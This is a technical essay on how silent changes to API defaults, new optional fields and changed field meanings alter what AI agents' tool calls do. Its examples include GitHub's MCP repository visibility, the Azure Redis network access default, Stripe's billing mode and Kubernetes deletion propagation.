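# Silent changes to API defaults and field meanings that alter the consequences of agent actions

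## How a call gets its effect when arguments are left out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as sending a message, paying an invoice or creating a file. Many of these actions take place on services that other companies run. The agent reaches a service through its API (application programming interface), the set of calls that the service accepts from other programs. A call names an action and gives values for some named arguments. An explicit argument is one the caller writes into the call. An omitted argument is an optional one the caller leaves out, and the default is the value or behaviour that applies in its place.

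Defaults matter because callers usually omit most of the arguments they could specify. A provider can change a default, or change how its service interprets a value, while every old call stays valid. An agent that sends the same call as before then gets a different effect.

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents and passes their calls on to a service. Under the standard's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server publishes a tool description for each tool, containing a name, text for the model to read, and a schema that lists the arguments with their types and marks the required ones. A call carries the tool's name and the arguments, plus some data about the protocol and the client. The standard also recommends that the agent's software show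 the inputs to the user before sending them, and that a person be able to refuse calls. That person is one example of a safeguard, meaning any rule, reviewer or program that can stop or hold an agent's call before it takes effect. Safeguards mostly judge a call by its explicit arguments.

### One call, from the model to the calendar

Google runs an MCP server for Google Calendar. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a budget review with Dana on Thursday at ten. The model reads the description of the tool `create_event` and writes these arguments:

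```json
{
  "summary": "Budget review",
  "startTime": "2026-12-10T10:00:00",
  "endTime": "2026-12-10T10:30:00",
  "attendees": [{ "email": "dana@example.com" }]
}
```

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists 23 fields for this tool, three of them required. This call fills four. Some of the 19 it omits control who is told about the meeting, who can read about it and when it takes place.

| Omitted argument | What applies instead | What determines it |
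|---|---|---|
| `notificationLevel` | ALL, so Dana gets an email | The tool's own default |
| `visibility` | The calendar's usual visibility | A setting on the calendar |
| `timeZone` | The user's time zone | The server looks it up |
| `calendarId` | The user's primary calendar | The tool's default, plus the account |
| `useDefaultReminders` | True, because the call lists no reminders of its own | A rule that depends on another argument |

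Several programs can supply a missing value, and the model is the first. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how well other models check tool calls, lists the places an argument value can come from: visible text, an earlier tool result, reformatting, inference, or a default in the tool's schema for something the user never mentioned. So a model that has read "Default: ALL" may write `notificationLevel: ALL` in the call. Today this has the same effect as leaving the argument out, but the explicit value will stay ALL even if Google changes the default before the call arrives.

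If the model leaves the field out, the MCP server has to handle the omission. A program can also call the Calendar API directly, where the matching argument is `sendUpdates`. Google's *Events*, the reference for that API, gives its default as false, with a warning that some emails might still go out. If the argument is left out, then, Dana gets an email when the request goes through the MCP server but probably none when the program calls the API directly. The MCP server presumably adds its own value when it passes the request on. The service can't distinguish that value from one the user chose, because anything an earlier layer fills in reaches the next layer as an explicit argument.

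A client library (or SDK), code that turns a programmer's instruction into a correctly formed request, often sits between the MCP server and the service. Some libraries pass omissions through. *Calendar API . events*, the documentation for Google's Python library, shows `sendUpdates=None` in the method for deleting events. None is Python's way of writing "no value", so the service seems to determine the value. Other libraries add values that the programmer left out. Recent libraries from Stripe, a payments company, send the API version that was current when Stripe released the library. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, changed its libraries to attach a checksum (a short code for detecting damaged data) to each upload, where developers previously had to ask for one. AWS's *Data Integrity Protections for Amazon S3* also names a configuration file setting and an environment variable that control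 this, so a value can also come from the machine on which the library runs.

The service's handler, the code that receives the call and produces its effect, fills in any arguments that are still missing. For instance, the calendar tool's description gives no default for guest permissions, but the Calendar API by default lets guests invite others and see the guest list, but not edit the event. The handler takes some values from account settings instead of its own code. Who can read the details of the budget review depends on a setting the calendar's owner chose earlier, and a Stripe request that specifies no version uses the account's default version.

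Each layer changes on its own schedule. Google's Chinese-language page for the same calendar tool, as it stood in August 2026, has no `useDefaultReminders` field, and on that page an unspecified notification level counts as ALL. On the current English page, the level for an unspecified value "depends on the action", although the field's own entry still gives ALL as the default. Translations lag, so the dates of these changes are uncertain. The underlying Calendar API has separate release notes, in which Google announced a new request parameter for event labels in 2026. A client library changes when a developer updates it, and an account setting changes when somebody with access to the account edits it. Google hosts its calendar MCP server, so a new release reaches every agent that uses the server without anyone having to install it. The agent's operator probably controls one or two of these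 layers.

### Defaults fixed in the caller and defaults decided by the service

When a provider changes a default, which callers get the new value, and when, depends on where the default is filled in. Lippert's *Optional argument corner cases, part four* gives an example in C#. A library offers a method `M` with an optional argument `b` whose default is `false`, and a programmer writes the call `M("{0}")`. The compiler fills in `b` on the caller's side, so the compiled program contains `M("{0}", false)`, though many people assume that the library fills in `b` when the call arrives. If the library's next version changes the default to `true`, existing callers go on passing `false` until someone recompiles them.

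Microsoft's *default arguments and versioning* gives the example of a Visual Basic method that adds sales tax at a default rate of 8.8 percent. The compiler writes the value 8.8 into every program that calls the method without specifying a rate. If the library's author later lowers the default to 7.8, those programs keep adding 8.8 percent until someone recompiles them.

A web service, by contrast, usually fills in a missing argument when it handles the request, so a new default applies to every caller at once, including callers whose own code hasn't changed in years. Lippert advises library authors who want this behaviour to offer a short method without the argument that calls a long method with it, which keeps the default inside the library.

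A default can be fixed in the caller or decided by the service, and neither is safe in general. One fixed in the caller goes out of date, which is bad when the new value is the correct one, as with a tax rate. If the service decides the default, a change can suddenly alter what a program does, which seems more worrying for an agent that publishes things or charges people.

Some defaults in an agent's calls are set by the caller and others by the service. A model that copies a default from a tool description into its call has fixed it in the caller, at least for that call. An MCP server installed as a package keeps its defaults until the operator updates it, while a hosted server's defaults can change without any action by the operator. An ordinary library update can also move a default from the service to the caller. Before version 9, Stripe's Ruby library sent no API version unless told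 to, so the account's setting applied. Later versions send the API version that was newest when they were released. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* recommends naming the version in each request, or using a library that fixes it, so that the customer's code determines the version instead of the settings page. Fixing the version of a service or library that a call uses is called version pinning.

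### The completed request and the three kinds of change

The completed request is the call after every omitted argument has a value. Some systems build it as a distinct step. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, decodes a request, applies the default values that belong to the request's API version, and only then processes the result. In most services the filling-in happens in scattered places, but the idea still applies, and a short formula captures it:

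E_v(a) = M_v(a + D_v)

Here *a* is the set of arguments sent, and *D_v* is the set of defaults in version *v*. The completed request, *a + D_v*, keeps everything in *a* and adds from *D_v* only the values whose names are missing from *a*. *M_v* is the meaning that version *v* gives to the completed request, and *E_v(a)* is the effect.

The letter *v* stands for the state of the whole path (the MCP server, library, service and settings) on a given day, even though each part may have its own version number. *D_v* contains rules, such as "use the calendar's own visibility", as well as constants. This distinction affects what providers promise. Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a design rule for its APIs, forbids changing a static default within a major version but exempts dynamic ones, such as an automatically assigned network address.

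When a call omits arguments, an outside observer can compute only part of the completed request. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) defines an argument's "effective value" as the value given in the call, or the default declared in the tool's schema if no value is given, or a special symbol meaning "server decides" if there is no declared default either. That symbol represents any default that the server computes or takes from its configuration, because the schema doesn't contain those defaults.

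With the formula, three kinds of change come apart.

**A new optional field** adds an entry to *D*. Say version *w* introduces a field *f* with default *d*, and nothing else changes in the defaults. An old call keeps its effect exactly when

M_w(a + D_v + {f: d}) = M_v(a + D_v)

which is what Google's rule asks for when it requires that a new field's default behaviour match the behaviour before the field existed. The event labels in the Calendar API are a tidy example: they work only for callers who send the new parameter with the value 1. When the equation fails, old calls start doing something new. Their authors could not have prevented this by being thorough, since nobody can fill in a field that doesn't exist yet.

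**A changed default** replaces the value in *D* for an existing name. SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, made such a change to GitHub's MCP server. A request for a new code repository that omitted `private` used to create a public one, and now creates a private one. The change affects only callers who omit the argument. Writing the value out is normally a full defence, but it can fail in protocol buffers, the message format behind many Google services, because a plain field set to `false` or 0 can look identical to a field nobody set. Google's *Unset field values* instructs developers to mark a field specially if they need to distinguish the two. Without that mark, an explicit `false` may count as an omission.

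**A changed meaning** alters *M* and leaves the arguments and defaults alone. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a tool that keeps its name, schema and "read-only" label while the program behind it begins writing records. The calendar tool could change more subtly. Under its August 2026 description, a `timeZone` argument overrode any offset in the start time, so `10:00:00Z` with `America/Los_Angeles` meant 10 a.m. in Los Angeles. The current description omits that rule. If the handler had also dropped it, the same two values would mean 10:00 UTC, which is 2 a.m. in Los Angeles in December. Writing out all 23 fields would not protect a caller from this kind of change.

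Where one of these changes alters what a call does and leaves its form valid, it is a behavioural breaking change.

### Why nothing fails visibly

Validation covers only *a*. The MCP server checks the names and types of the arguments against the schema, so an old call passes because its arguments haven't changed. Changing a default may not change the schema. MCP has a notification for changes to the list of tools, but the standard only recommends sending it, and only to clients that have subscribed. If the change is in the service behind the MCP server, the list of tools stays the same, so there is no change to notify clients about.

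The service then correctly reports success, because the call itself worked. In MCP, a failed call returns with `isError` set to true, which covers problems such as invalid input and broken connections. Sending an event to forty guests before the user wanted any of them to know about it doesn't count as an error. Google's calendar tool returns the finished event with its visibility and guest permissions, which an attentive agent could check. The returned event has no field for notifications, though, so the agent can't tell from it whether any guest got an email.

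The change is also hard to spot in the log, which typically holds the tool's name, the arguments and the result. For an old call, the name and arguments are identical before and after the change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied a related problem, shell commands that get garbled between the agent and the program that runs them. They point out that the usual record of an agent's run contains the call and its result but not what each program in between received. In the coding sessions they examined, when Claude Code's command tool altered a call's backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. That figure doesn't carry over to changed defaults, but the same information is missing from the record.

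No one can recover the missing information from the call afterwards. Kim and Kang (2026) observe in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary MCP call does not identify the handler that determines its meaning, which also lets a call written for one version run on another. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the public registry of MCP servers keeps no versions of tool descriptions, so its data does not show changes in a tool's behaviour either.

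The AWS checksum change, by contrast, did fail visibly in one place. AWS introduced the new default on January 16, 2025. Outscale, one of the other companies whose storage services accept the same calls as Amazon's, did not yet support the checksums. It reports in its *AWS SDK and CLI Compatibility Warning* that uploads from the updated libraries came back with error 400 and the message "trailing checksum is not supported". Customers knew at once that something had changed, and Outscale could list the affected library versions and suggest workarounds. They got that warning only because Outscale's service rejected the checksums, whereas Amazon's own service accepted the same uploads.

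## New optional fields that change what old calls do

When a provider adds an optional field to an API, the effect of old calls depends on the default the provider chose for that field. Providers often add such fields, and many tell customers that this is always safe, but their reason is only that old calls stay valid without code changes.

### What providers promise

In May 2022 Stripe listed "Adding new optional request parameters to existing API methods" among the changes it considered backward-compatible, with no condition on what happens when a caller omits the parameter. Stripe put incompatible changes into a new dated version and left customers on their old one until they chose to upgrade, but compatible changes could reach customers before they upgraded.

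Stripe's current upgrade guide no longer contains the list, although Stripe still linked to it in November 2025. Stripe's *Versioning* now promises more generally that customers can move to any monthly release without changing their code. Since September 2024, Stripe has kept breaking changes out of its monthly releases and saved them for two major releases a year. Its practice looks much the same as before. Stripe's *Changelog* for October 2026 marks support for a new bank account token parameter as "Non-breaking". Remote OpenClaw's *Upgrading Stripe Versions*, a third-party copy of a Stripe guide from around May 2026, still classes new optional request parameters as compatible and changes in behaviour as breaking, so a new parameter that altered what old calls do would fit both categories.

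Stripe probably means the harmless kind. In the notes to its Node.js library, Stripe describes adding a new value to a response together with a new request parameter. This can't break existing uses if the service returns the new value only to callers who send the parameter, but the 2022 list doesn't include that condition.

*API changes* (2025), from another payments company, Checkout.com, also counts new optional request fields as backward-compatible without any condition. The same list includes new types of webhook event (messages that the service sends to a customer's own server), which Checkout.com justifies because customers receive only the events they have subscribed to. It gives no comparable assurance for request fields. Checkout.com promises to contact customers in advance only about breaking changes, so a new optional field may well arrive unannounced. Montonio, a smaller payment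 provider with a very similar list, says explicitly that such changes come "without advance notice".

Google also allows new optional fields within a major version, but its design rule, AIP-180, requires that omitting the field reproduce the earlier behaviour, a condition the payment companies leave out. Google bases this on what it calls semantic compatibility, meaning that old code must keep getting what most reasonable developers would expect. It concedes that this can take judgment, and calls the guidance indicative rather than complete.

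Providers define "backward-compatible" differently, and they disagree about more than request fields. Checkout.com counts longer text values and reformatted identifiers as compatible, while Google treats a raised length limit or a changed value format as breaking. An operator whose agent uses several services can't assume the term means the same thing in each changelog.

### Google's page_size example

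In October 2025 Google expanded AIP-180 with an example of how hard its condition can be to meet. A method that used to return every item gets a `page_size` field, which limits how many items come back at once. If the default is smaller than the number of items a caller used to receive, old programs will treat the shortened list as complete.

Suppose a billing service has a method that has always returned all unpaid invoices. The provider then adds `page_size` with a default of 50, so the response contains only the first 50 invoices and a marker for fetching more. A business with 340 unpaid invoices sends its usual call and gets 50. Its program has no code to fetch the other 290, because it never needed to request a second page.

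In the notation of the previous section, the old effect M_v(a + D_v) is a list of 340 invoices, and the new effect M_w(a + D_v + {page_size: 50}) is a list of 50. The two are equal only for customers with 50 invoices or fewer, so the change is breaking for some customers but not others. A business with 30 unpaid invoices sees no difference until it has 51, perhaps a year after the release, when nobody is thinking about the changelog any more.

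Only an unlimited default would satisfy the condition for everyone, but Google advises against methods that return everything. A provider that wants to add pagination therefore has to keep the unlimited default for old callers or wait for a new major version.

The call in this example only reads data, so a safeguard might let it through without review, but agents act on what they read. After the change, an agent told to suspend every account whose owner is missing from the list of paying customers would suspend all the paying customers from the 51st onwards. Each suspension would be a well-formed call with an explicit account number, and a reviewer who looked at one would find nothing odd.

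### Fields that add a behaviour, fields that remove one, and fields out of reach

Some new fields turn on new behaviour. Calls that omit them work as before, as with event labels in Google's Calendar API, so the provider is right to call the change compatible. Such a field can still cause trouble if the provider later changes its default, as Stripe did with the subscription billing mode it added in 2025.

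Other new fields let callers opt out of a behaviour introduced at the same time. Setting a large `page_size` overrides the new limit, and an AWS setting turns off the new automatic checksums. Callers get the new behaviour unless they learn about the change and opt out.

Agents have some advantage over ordinary programs here. A model usually rereads the tool descriptions each session, so it may find a new field and set it sensibly without anyone updating code. This works only if the description explains what happens when the field is omitted. It also doesn't help with a script the agent wrote earlier that still runs every night, because the script keeps sending the old call. A model that finds the field may also set it badly. If the description only mentions "public network access" and the user wants a data store for a website, some models might well write `true`.

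Finally, a field can exist in the service but be missing from the tool description. The agent then has no proper way to set it, even if the user asks, so the MCP server's author or the service itself determines the value. An outdated client library can cause the same problem. In Java, Go and .NET, each release of Stripe's library works with a single API version, so an MCP server built on an old release may be unable to send newer fields. Stripe warns that a request fails if it targets a version that requires a parameter the library doesn't support. If the missing parameter is optional, the request goes through with the default.

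### Public network access on the Azure MCP Server

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, which lets agents create and manage resources on the company's cloud, shows two of these situations in consecutive releases. One of its tools creates a Redis resource, which stores data in a server's memory so applications can read it quickly. One sample prompt in the documentation asks for a store named "session-store", so the contents can be sensitive.

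An earlier edition of Microsoft's reference for this tool lists five arguments: the resource's name, its location, its size and price tier, whether to allow access keys, and any add-on modules. None of them concerns the network, so if a user told an agent to keep the store off the public internet, the agent had no field for that instruction.

The service behind the tool did have such a setting, which Wang (2025) announced on October 31, 2025, in *Introducing the PublicNetworkAccess property to Azure Managed Redis*. It let customers block public traffic without also setting up a private connection to the store, and Wang recommended disabling public access for better security. Wang called the change to the service a "security-related breaking change" and tied it to a new API version. Versions without the property would be retired in October 2026, and programs still using them would then get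 an error.

The MCP server changed the same setting much more quietly. Kim and Kang found that in release 2.0.0-beta.31, the tool sent `publicNetworkAccess: Enabled` with every request to create a Redis store. The service received what looked like a deliberate request for public access, even if the user had never mentioned the network. Release beta.32 added a `public-network-access` option, which defaulted to false, so an agent that sent the same arguments as before now requested a store closed to the public internet.

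| What the agent's call contains | Request from beta.31 | Request from beta.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network | Public access enabled | Public access disabled |
| `public-network-access: false` | The code doesn't use this option | Public access disabled |
| `public-network-access: true` | The code doesn't use this option | Public access enabled |

Kim and Kang made the same calls to beta.31 and beta.32 with thirty resource names, leaving out the network option. They captured the outgoing requests on their own machine, so no real stores were created. The beta.31 requests set public access to enabled, and the beta.32 requests set it to disabled. The thirty names aren't thirty independent cases, because the same few lines of code run each time, but the test confirms that the network setting changes between the releases whatever the store is called. It doesn't show how many companies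 ended up with publicly reachable stores, or whether some had their own Azure rules that would have blocked the request. The source code of eight releases, four without the option and four with it, shows the same division.

The middle row of the table shows that writing a value out does not always protect the caller. On GitHub's MCP server, an explicit `private: true` produced a private repository both before and after the default changed. On beta.31, an explicit `false` would have given no protection because nothing in the code used the value.

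This change was in the safe direction, because people who upgraded got closed stores where they had previously got open ones. Anyone who needed public access would soon find that their application couldn't connect, and could then set the option to true. The opposite change would be much harder to notice, because an open store still works for its owner. Downgrading from beta.32 to beta.31, say because of an unrelated bug, would make that change.

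Microsoft's choice would have broken Google's rule, though the rule doesn't bind Microsoft and AIP-180 makes some allowance for beta releases like this one. To keep the old behaviour for callers who omit the option, Microsoft would have had to set the default to true, which would have left more stores open to the internet. The rule preserves whatever callers had before, including a bad default. Microsoft could also have made the option required, so that old calls failed until someone chose a value. Google understandably forbids new required fields within a major version, because they stop working programs. But for a setting that determines who can reach stored data, a failed call seems preferable to a silent change in either direction, at least if the agent can read the error and ask its user.

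The code change was clearly titled "Disable publicnetworkaccess by default", but operators don't necessarily read code changes. A later edition of Microsoft's tool reference describes the new argument as "Whether public network access is allowed" and gives no default, although the entry for access keys, two rows above, does. The tool has the same labels, such as "destructive" and "read only", in both editions, so a safeguard that sorts tools by label would have treated both releases alike.

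The operator may not have chosen the upgrade either. According to Microsoft's *CHANGELOG* for August 2025, the Azure server updated itself by default, with new releases every Tuesday and Thursday. If that still held for the 2.0 betas, an agent could have created an open store one day and a closed one the next without its operator doing anything. In its April announcement of version 2.0, Microsoft (2026) also described companies running one central copy of the server for all their developers and internal agents. Upgrading that copy changes the default for all of them at once.

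### Which calls a new notification field would expose

The same problem could occur with notifications. If a provider started emailing people about updates and added an optional field to turn the emails off, every old call would send them. The Azure case shows that a new optional field can change what old calls do, but it is unclear whether any provider has introduced notifications this way.

Existing defaults give an idea of the exposure. Google's calendar MCP server emails guests by default, while the Calendar API behind it probably doesn't. If a team has built its own calendar tool directly on the API, with no notification field, and later switches its agent to Google's server, the agent's draft meetings will start arriving in people's inboxes even if it leaves out the same things as before. For the agent, the switch adds a new optional field that is "on" by default.

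The calendar call lists its guests, so a reviewer can see who might hear about the event. The risk is greater when the service already holds the list of recipients, such as a support ticket's watchers, the people who share a file or a video channel's subscribers. A call that lowers a ticket's priority needs only the ticket's number and the new priority. If the provider had just added update emails, that call could email two hundred people it doesn't list, and an agent tidying up five hundred old tickets would do this for each one.

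Notifications are also harder to take back than network access, because nobody can recall an email once it has reached its readers. The owner of a Redis store who discovers that it is open can close it in Azure's settings, which limits the damage if nobody has found it yet.

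## Changed default values

An old call can also have a different effect when a provider changes the default value of an existing field. API design rules are stricter about changing defaults than about adding fields, but providers still change them, including defaults that determine whether code is public, how much an invoice comes to and what a deletion removes.

### What the rules forbid

Google's AIP-180 has a rule headed "Default values must not change". In its example, a service records every new book as fiction unless the caller gives a genre. If the provider made nonfiction the default, a call without a genre would still be valid but would wrongly record the book as nonfiction, so Google counts the change as breaking and forbids it within a major version.

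The rule exempts dynamic defaults, which supply many of the values agents leave out. The budget review's visibility and time zone, for instance, came from the calendar's and the user's settings. A provider that changed how it works out such a value could argue that no default had changed. Google's looser rule against behaviour changes that are likely to break reasonable code might apply here, but it relies on the provider's judgment.

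MongoDB's *IPA-116*, part of the company's standard for its own APIs, likewise forbids changing a field's default within a version. It permits changes to the underlying logic that produce different results, as long as the structure of the response stays the same. Read literally, these rules stop a team from switching a default from A to B but let it change what A does. However, the standard also tells teams to consider changes in behaviour, and notes that working out how these affect customers often takes intensive data analysis.

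Both companies allow a default to change in a new version, so the protection depends on who chooses the version a call uses. A caller that chooses its own version keeps the old default until it switches versions. If a library or an account administrator chooses the version, the default can change without the caller deciding to switch.

### Why providers change defaults anyway

Developers choose a default by guessing what most callers want, and they sometimes guess wrong. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) examined why developers of large cloud programs, such as the database HBase, change default settings. They were often responding to a reported problem. For ten of the 32 numeric settings in one part of the analysis, they changed the default to stop failures in live systems, often without much confidence in the new value. They later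 changed even some defaults that they had tested and benchmarked before setting, so a caller may face more than one change. The study covered settings in configuration files, not API arguments, but developers probably change API defaults for similar reasons.

Providers also change defaults for safety, and GitHub's change to repository visibility is the clearest example. Another motive is to get customers to use new products. Stripe built a new way of calculating subscription bills and offers some features only to subscriptions that use it, which gives the company a reason to make it the default for new subscriptions.

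Defaults also change to make an interface simpler. Kubernetes had several kinds of controller, objects that keep a set of programs running, and their defaults differed. The kind meant for databases used to apply an edited configuration to a running copy only after somebody deleted that copy. Owens (2018), in *Core Workloads API GA*, explains that Kubernetes made automatic replacement the default for every kind. It did this in a new API version, he writes, because changing a released version would have broken a compatibility promise. One default is easier to remember than several, but a database set up under the new default restarts its copies after an edit, whereas under the old one they would have kept running with the old configuration until somebody deleted them.

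Merging tools can have a similar effect. GitHub (2025) has been combining related tools on its MCP server to simplify the server and make the model's reasoning clearer. One of the old tools created and submitted a code review in a single step. The merged tool has a required `method` argument and an optional `event` argument for the review action. An agent can now leave out information that used to be part of the tool's name, so the tool needs a default for when it does.

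### Publishing: repository visibility on GitHub's MCP server

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. The tool `create_repository` requires only a name, so an agent asked to set up a repository for a client project could reasonably send this:

```json
{ "name": "client-migration" }
```

Until June 2026, a call that gave only a name created a public repository. The MCP server set the visibility itself instead of leaving it to GitHub's main service. GitHub's test of the tool checked that, for such a call, the server sent `"private": false` and an empty description. Nobody may ever have chosen this default. The server is written in Go, a programming language in which an unset true-or-false value is false, and the function that read the missing argument seems to have returned that value. The server then passed it on as if the caller had specified it.

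SamMorrowDrums proposed the change in pull request 2694, and a colleague merged it on June 15, 2026. The new code treats a missing `private` as true.

| `private` in the agent's call | Repository before the change | Repository after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Public | Private |
| `true` | Private | Private |
| `false` | Public | Public |

SamMorrowDrums gave safety as the reason, because an agent or script that left out the argument could accidentally publish a project's code, settings and past changes. The pull request describes this as a risk but cites no cases of it, so the number of repositories made public this way is unknown.

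Creating the repository does little harm by itself, because the repository is empty. The client's files are exposed when the agent uploads them with `push_files`. That tool takes five arguments (owner, repository, branch, files and message), all of them required and none related to visibility. A reviewer looking at the upload would see no missing arguments, but its effect still depends on a default that the server applied when the repository was created and that GitHub stored with it.

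GitHub had recognised the same danger for people six years earlier. *Default visibility for new repositories* (2020) announced that the website would preselect "Private" for users who had signed in through their organisation's single sign-on, to keep them from accidentally pushing company data to public repositories. A person filling in the web form sees which option is selected before clicking, but an agent that leaves out the argument sees only the tool description. The old description, "Whether repo should be private", did not say that leaving it out would make the repository public. The new description gives the default in words and in the schema.

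That makes this change easier to spot than many others for anyone who compares tool descriptions between releases. The version number is less helpful. GitHub (2026) published the new default in release 1.4.0 on June 17, two days after the merge, and by the usual convention, going from 1.3 to 1.4 means that features have been added and old uses still work. Under Google's rule, the project would have had to wait for version 2.0, and agents would have kept creating public repositories in the meantime. GitHub's choice seems right, since it is easy to make a private repository public later, but someone may copy a repository that was wrongly made public before the mistake is fixed.

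### Charging: Stripe's billing mode

Stripe took five months to make an optional new billing behaviour the default for new subscriptions. Stripe's *Adds billing mode to control how prorations and invoices for subscriptions are calculated* introduced the field `billing_mode` in a preview version in April 2025, with the values `classic`, which keeps the old calculations, and `flexible`, which uses new ones. The general release followed in June, and Stripe's *Adds billing mode for more flexible subscriptions behavior* (2025) stated that by default it had no impact on existing or new subscriptions. That was true of the June version, but in August Stripe's *Makes flexible billing mode the default for new subscriptions* (2025) changed the default to `flexible` in a preview version, and at the end of September Stripe extended the change to the general version.

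| API version of the request | Billing mode if the caller omits it |
|---|---|
| 2025-04-30.preview | Classic |
| 2025-06-30.basil | Classic |
| 2025-08-27.preview | Flexible |
| 2025-09-30.clover and later | Flexible |

Stripe labelled the new default a breaking change and explained that users can keep the old one by sending `classic` explicitly. Requests under older API versions still default to `classic`. This meets Google's and MongoDB's standards for how a provider should change a default.

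The modes differ most visibly in prorations, the partial charges and credits that arise when a customer changes plan in the middle of a billing period. Stripe's *Prorations* gives the example of a customer who starts on a $10 monthly plan on April 1. On April 11, the business moves the customer to a $20 plan with prorations turned off for that update, so the customer pays nothing extra. On April 21, with a third of the month remaining, the business moves the customer back to the $10 plan and asks for an immediate invoice.

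| Part of the April 21 invoice | Classic | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the unused third of the month | One third of $20: −$6.67 | One third of $10: −$3.33 |
| Charge for the same third on the $10 plan | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Total | −$3.34 | $0 |

Classic mode bases the credit on the current price, although the customer never paid the $20 rate. The customer therefore gets ten days on the better plan at no extra cost, plus a $3.34 credit. Flexible mode uses what the customer paid for the period, so the two amounts cancel out. The new result is more sensible, but the same three calls produce a different invoice.

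None of those calls has to specify the billing mode. The service sets it when the agent creates the subscription on April 1 and still applies it to the update on April 21, so the default on April 1 determines what the update costs. As with the GitHub upload, someone who reviews only the later call can't find the billing mode in it.

Flexible mode can also benefit the customer. In another of Stripe's examples, a customer with a $5 coupon has a $10 item and a $20 item, and cancels the cheaper one halfway through the month. Classic mode splits the coupon evenly between the two items for the calculation and credits $2.50. Flexible mode assigns $1.66 of the coupon to the cheaper item, in proportion to its price, and credits $4.17.

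Usage charges can be higher in Stripe's flexible billing mode than in its classic mode. Stripe's *Compare classic and flexible billing mode* describes a customer who makes 1,000 calls to a business's software at 10 cents per hundred, then another 500 after the price rises to 15 cents per hundred. Classic mode bills only the 500 calls made after the price change, for $0.75. Flexible mode also bills the first 1,000 calls at the old price, for a total of $1.75.

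The new default can also change the date of a charge. When a customer goes from a free plan to a paid one, classic mode, the old default, restarts the billing period and invoices immediately. Flexible mode, the new default, keeps the billing date and adds the charge to the next regular invoice unless the caller requests an immediate one. If a support agent upgrades a customer under flexible mode and unlocks the paid features as soon as the call succeeds, the invoice may not go out for most of a month, and the business may not yet have a working payment method for the customer.

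A changed default can also alter the effect of an argument that the caller sets explicitly. A business might add a one-time setup fee to an existing subscription and send `proration_behavior=always_invoice`. If nothing else in the update would trigger an invoice, a classic subscription produces one immediately, while a flexible subscription holds the fee for a later invoice. The effect of `always_invoice` therefore depends on a different argument that someone omitted when creating the subscription.

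### How a library update moves the default

A business's new subscriptions can change from classic to flexible billing when it updates Stripe's Node.js library, even if its own code stays the same. Recent Stripe libraries send the API version that was current when Stripe released them. If a program sends a customer and a price but omits `billing_mode`, an older copy of the library requests an older API version and creates a classic subscription. After an update to release 19.1.0, which sends version 2025-09-30.clover, the same code creates a flexible one.

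This is consistent with Stripe's rule that old versions keep their default, because updating the library changed the API version. Stripe's *Enable increased flexibility for subscriptions* warns that upgrading the API version changes the billing mode of new subscriptions, but a developer who thinks they are only updating a library may not look there.

Developers do get a warning from the library's version number. When the billing field first appeared in April, the Node.js library was on version 18 and the Python library on version 12. Stripe lists 19.1.0 and 13.0.1 as the releases with the new default, and its libraries for other languages also moved to a new major version. A project that accepts only minor updates would have stayed on the old major version. A Python project that lists `stripe` as a dependency with no version gets the newest release the next time somebody builds it from scratch.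 A coding agent told to update all dependencies could make the same change in good faith, since the program would still run and its tests might well pass.

In Ruby, Python, PHP and Node.js, a developer can update the library and still specify an older API version in the code, which is one form of version pinning. Java, Go and .NET don't allow this, so a team that updates the library for an unrelated bug fix also gets the new default. To keep the old calculations, the team must set `classic` in each call that creates a subscription.

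Stripe's Python library before version 6 and its Node.js library before version 12 use the account's default API version, so a colleague who upgrades that version in Stripe's settings also changes the default subscription mode for every program that relies on it. Stripe allows 72 hours to roll back the upgrade. A rollback restores the old default for future subscriptions, but flexible subscriptions created before the rollback stay flexible because Stripe offers no way to convert them to classic.

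Stripe's web dashboard has its own billing mode setting, which defaults to classic for existing customers. An employee who creates a subscription in the dashboard and an agent that creates one through a newly updated library can therefore put two customers with the same plan on different billing rules. The subscription that Stripe returns includes its billing mode, so anyone who checks it can see the difference.

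### Deleting: what Kubernetes removes along with a controller

In Kubernetes, each running copy of a program lives in a Pod, and a controller such as a Deployment maintains the right number of Pods. When deleting a Deployment, the caller can use the `propagationPolicy` argument to choose what happens to its Pods. `Orphan` leaves the Pods running without their controller, while `Background` and `Foreground` delete them too.

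The default for callers who omit this argument changed with the API version apps/v1, which arrived in Kubernetes 1.9. Owens announced that under apps/v1 Kubernetes would delete the Pods along with their owner. According to an older edition of Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, extensions/v1beta1, apps/v1beta1 and apps/v1beta2 leave the Pods in place by default, while apps/v1 deletes them. Deletion is still the default in the edition for release 1.36.

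The version is part of the request's address. Two delete requests for the same Deployment could therefore differ only in whether the address contained `apps/v1beta2` or `apps/v1`, and one would leave a website running while the other took it down.

Some callers had good reason to want the old behaviour. A controller identifies its Pods by a selector, and Kubernetes had recently made selectors uneditable, so an operator who wants to change one has to delete the controller and create another. Under the old default, the existing Pods could keep serving visitors during the switch. If a script written for this purpose was later moved to apps/v1 because Kubernetes had deprecated the older versions, it would shut the service down partway through unless someone set `propagationPolicy` to `Orphan`.

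Owens expected most users not to notice the change, because many of them used kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. At that time, kubectl reduced the number of Pods to zero before deleting a controller, so their Pods disappeared whatever the API's default was. The change affected programs that called the API directly, as an agent's tool may well do. Testing a new default at the command line can therefore give a misleading picture of how an agent's calls will behave.

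The response gives few details about what the call deletes. In an example from Kubernetes, a successful deletion returns the status "Success" with the Deployment's name, kind and identifier, but doesn't list its Pods. With background deletion, Kubernetes removes the controller first and then cleans up the Pods. An agent that checks straight after the call may still find the Pods running and conclude that the deletion left them in place.

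### Relying on a safer default where an older version still runs

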